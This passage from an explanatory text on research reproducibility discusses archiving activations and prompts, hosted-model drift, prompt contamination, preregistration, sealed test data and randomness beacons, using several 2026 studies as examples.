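| Stored activations | Repeat the clustering, or try another method, without running the model | Whether they came from the stated model and prompts, unless someone reruns it |
| Split assignments | Look for related questions on both sides of the split | Whether the researcher looked at the held-out half early |
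| Seeds | Repeat the same random choices | How many other seeds the researcher tried |
| Software versions | Rebuild the same environment | Whether the result depends on that environment |
| Fitted projection and cluster rule | Sort new answers with the researcher's own rule | Whether the clusters are real groups |
| Discarded runs | Count the attempts and check whether the exclusions favoured the result | Runs that the researcher never recorded |

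The split assignments should include each question's source, since nobody can check for a grouped split without it. The code needs a revision number, as the model does. When Punglia and colleagues examined the software behind an earlier language study, the release did not identify which version had produced the published results. They could therefore describe how the public code worked, but not how those results were produced.

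An archive can preserve prompts exactly even if they are a biased selection. Sion first planned to look for the end point of the path not taken. In all 300 pilot prompts, this was the end point with the smallest reward printed in the prompt, so a program could find it without following any path. Sion therefore changed the target before recording activations. If the flaw had remained, the hashes would still have matched and the reruns would still have been identical.

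Other people can find a flaw like this by reading the prompts, but they can't see prompts that the researcher left out. If the researcher in the invented study had removed 500 questions that gave uninteresting answers and saved only the other 2,000, the archive would still look complete. The researcher therefore needs to publish the original list and the rule for choosing from it.

### Models that change and prompts that leak

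Archived prompts may not reproduce a study's results if the model runs only on a company's servers. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) points out that the company can change or withdraw such a model. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou documented an early case of such a change in 2023. They asked two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 whether numbers were prime. The March version was right 84 per cent of the time and the June version 51 per cent.

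Providers now often offer dated model versions that are supposed to stay the same, but these help only if a researcher requests a specific version, and the provider can still retire it. *Nothing Breaks* (2026) reports that its team discarded 345 runs because they had not fixed which model would handle the requests.

Saving the outputs gives partial protection if a hosted model is withdrawn. For *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026), a study of Anthropic's hosted model Claude Opus 5, the researchers saved the exact bytes of every request and the full response or error. They then recalculated all the scores from these files without contacting the model. Other people could still check the scoring after a withdrawal, but they couldn't test the model on new prompts.

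Activation studies are harder to repeat than studies of text output, because hosted services normally return text and not activations. Outside researchers can't repeat the emotion study on Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its prompts, since they don't have the weights. A study of an open-weight model can be repeated only if someone has kept a copy of the weights. Hatta notes that even with all the training code and data, another team might not be able to rebuild exactly the same model.

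Publishing held-out prompts also makes them less useful for testing later models. Developers train models on text from the web, which may include the published questions and their answers. A later model might have memorized the answers, so it would make fewer mistakes and hedge less. The "doubt" cluster could then shrink or disappear, even if the later model represents doubt in the same way as the original. Researchers can still use the prompts to reproduce the original result, because the original model's weights haven't changed.

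Published prompts can also become less useful for confirming results if researchers tune their methods to them, as with any reused confirmation set. When the set is public, many teams can do this at once, and nobody can count their attempts.

The researcher can keep some prompts private and publish only their hash, then release them once the test is over. The researcher can also publish a program that generates prompts. Sion produced the development and test prompts with different seeds and checked that they shared no names. Anyone can use such a program to make new prompts, though a model trained on many old ones could still learn their format.

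### Showing that the hypothesis came first

Records can also help establish the order of events. In a preregistration, researchers publicly record their hypothesis, analysis and criterion for success before running the test. Many also save the analysis code as a tagged commit, a labelled snapshot in a version-control system. The date of a commit normally comes from the researcher's own computer, so an outside timestamp, such as one from the public registry Open Science Framework (OSF), is stronger evidence. *TypedCSIP* (2026) notes that revising a plan on OSF creates a new record and leaves the old one in place.

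Modgil (2026), in *Readable Is Not Steerable*, used preregistration in three studies of networks trained on simulated fluid flow. In the last two, the software loaded the test data only if the registered plan was unchanged and the final evaluation script requested it. Modgil also saved the hash of every network before opening the data. One criterion required a particular adjustable direction to appear with at least four of five new seeds. It appeared with three, which could easily have passed for success without the registered criterion. Modgil reported only partial support.

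Sion sealed the test data in a similar way and kept the criterion even though the method had done badly during development. On the test data, the method identified the right state in both prompts of a pair 2.0 per cent of the time, compared with 19.5 per cent for a simple method that used only features of the text and the model's choice. Sion acknowledges that the seal was procedural and that an administrator could still have opened the data.

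Researchers can avoid this weakness by registering their plan before the test data exist. *Stand-In Effects and Pooling Amplification* (2026), which tested models that predict video games, did this with a public randomness beacon, a service that publishes a new unpredictable number every 30 seconds. OSF recorded the registration at 06:27:24 UTC on 6 November 2026. The plan required the researchers to calculate every test seed from a number due at 06:29:00, so they couldn't have known the seeds when they registered. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026) similarly named a beacon value two hours in advance.

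*TypedCSIP* took its seeds from the hash of an earlier registration. This prevents researchers from changing the seeds after seeing the study's results. It is weaker than a beacon because the researchers knew the hash before they registered the study and could have tried the seeds first.

A beacon would help less in the invented study if it only chose 2,000 questions from an existing collection, because the researcher might already have run the model on the whole collection and know what a random sample would give. A beacon works best when the questions are new.

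Archived records cannot rule out that someone looked at the data earlier without recording it. *Stand-In Effects and Pooling Amplification* discusses this problem in BioWM-Eval, an earlier study of biological systems. The BioWM-Eval researchers saved their rules less than an hour before the first result of an important comparison, but the rules did not name that comparison as the main one. The researchers had also already run a similar comparison on the same two held-out experiments, and they had kept no version history. As a result, nobody can now tell whether they chose the main comparison before or after seeing its result.

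The researchers later looked for data in the project's archive that nobody had opened. They classified 67 recordings as "opened or unknown" and none as unopened, because a missing entry in an access log doesn't prove that nobody opened the recording. This is a sensible rule for any old data set with incomplete records.

A registered plan can still contain an undemanding test. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* describes a preregistered comparison on 556 questions in which the original settings produced no readable answers. The new settings were therefore almost certain to do better, so their success meant little even though the plan clearly came before the result.

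Researchers can explore first and plan only the later test. This answers the objection, raised by some researchers, that exploratory work can't be planned. Nobody could have registered a hypothesis about the "doubt" cluster before finding it, and a strict plan might have stopped the researcher from looking. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) began with a pilot on 40 neurons, then set written rules, then extended the work to more neurons. Labels in the paper can then distinguish exploratory results from planned tests. Modgil marks every result as confirmatory, exploratory or post hoc (chosen after seeing the results), and *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) adds a label for analyses whose rule the researchers wrote down late but before seeing the result.

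The objection has more force when something unexpected happens during the test itself. Researchers can change a preregistered plan, but they need to record the changes. In a preregistered circuit study, Mahale kept an append-only file of deviations and noted whether each decision came before or after the result it affected. In the video game study, automatic checks stopped the run twice, once because of an error in the access log and once because a rounding limit was too strict. Each time, the researchers published an explanation before continuing. They then regenerated the data from the same seeds, and all 84 units they compared were identical to those from the stopped runs.
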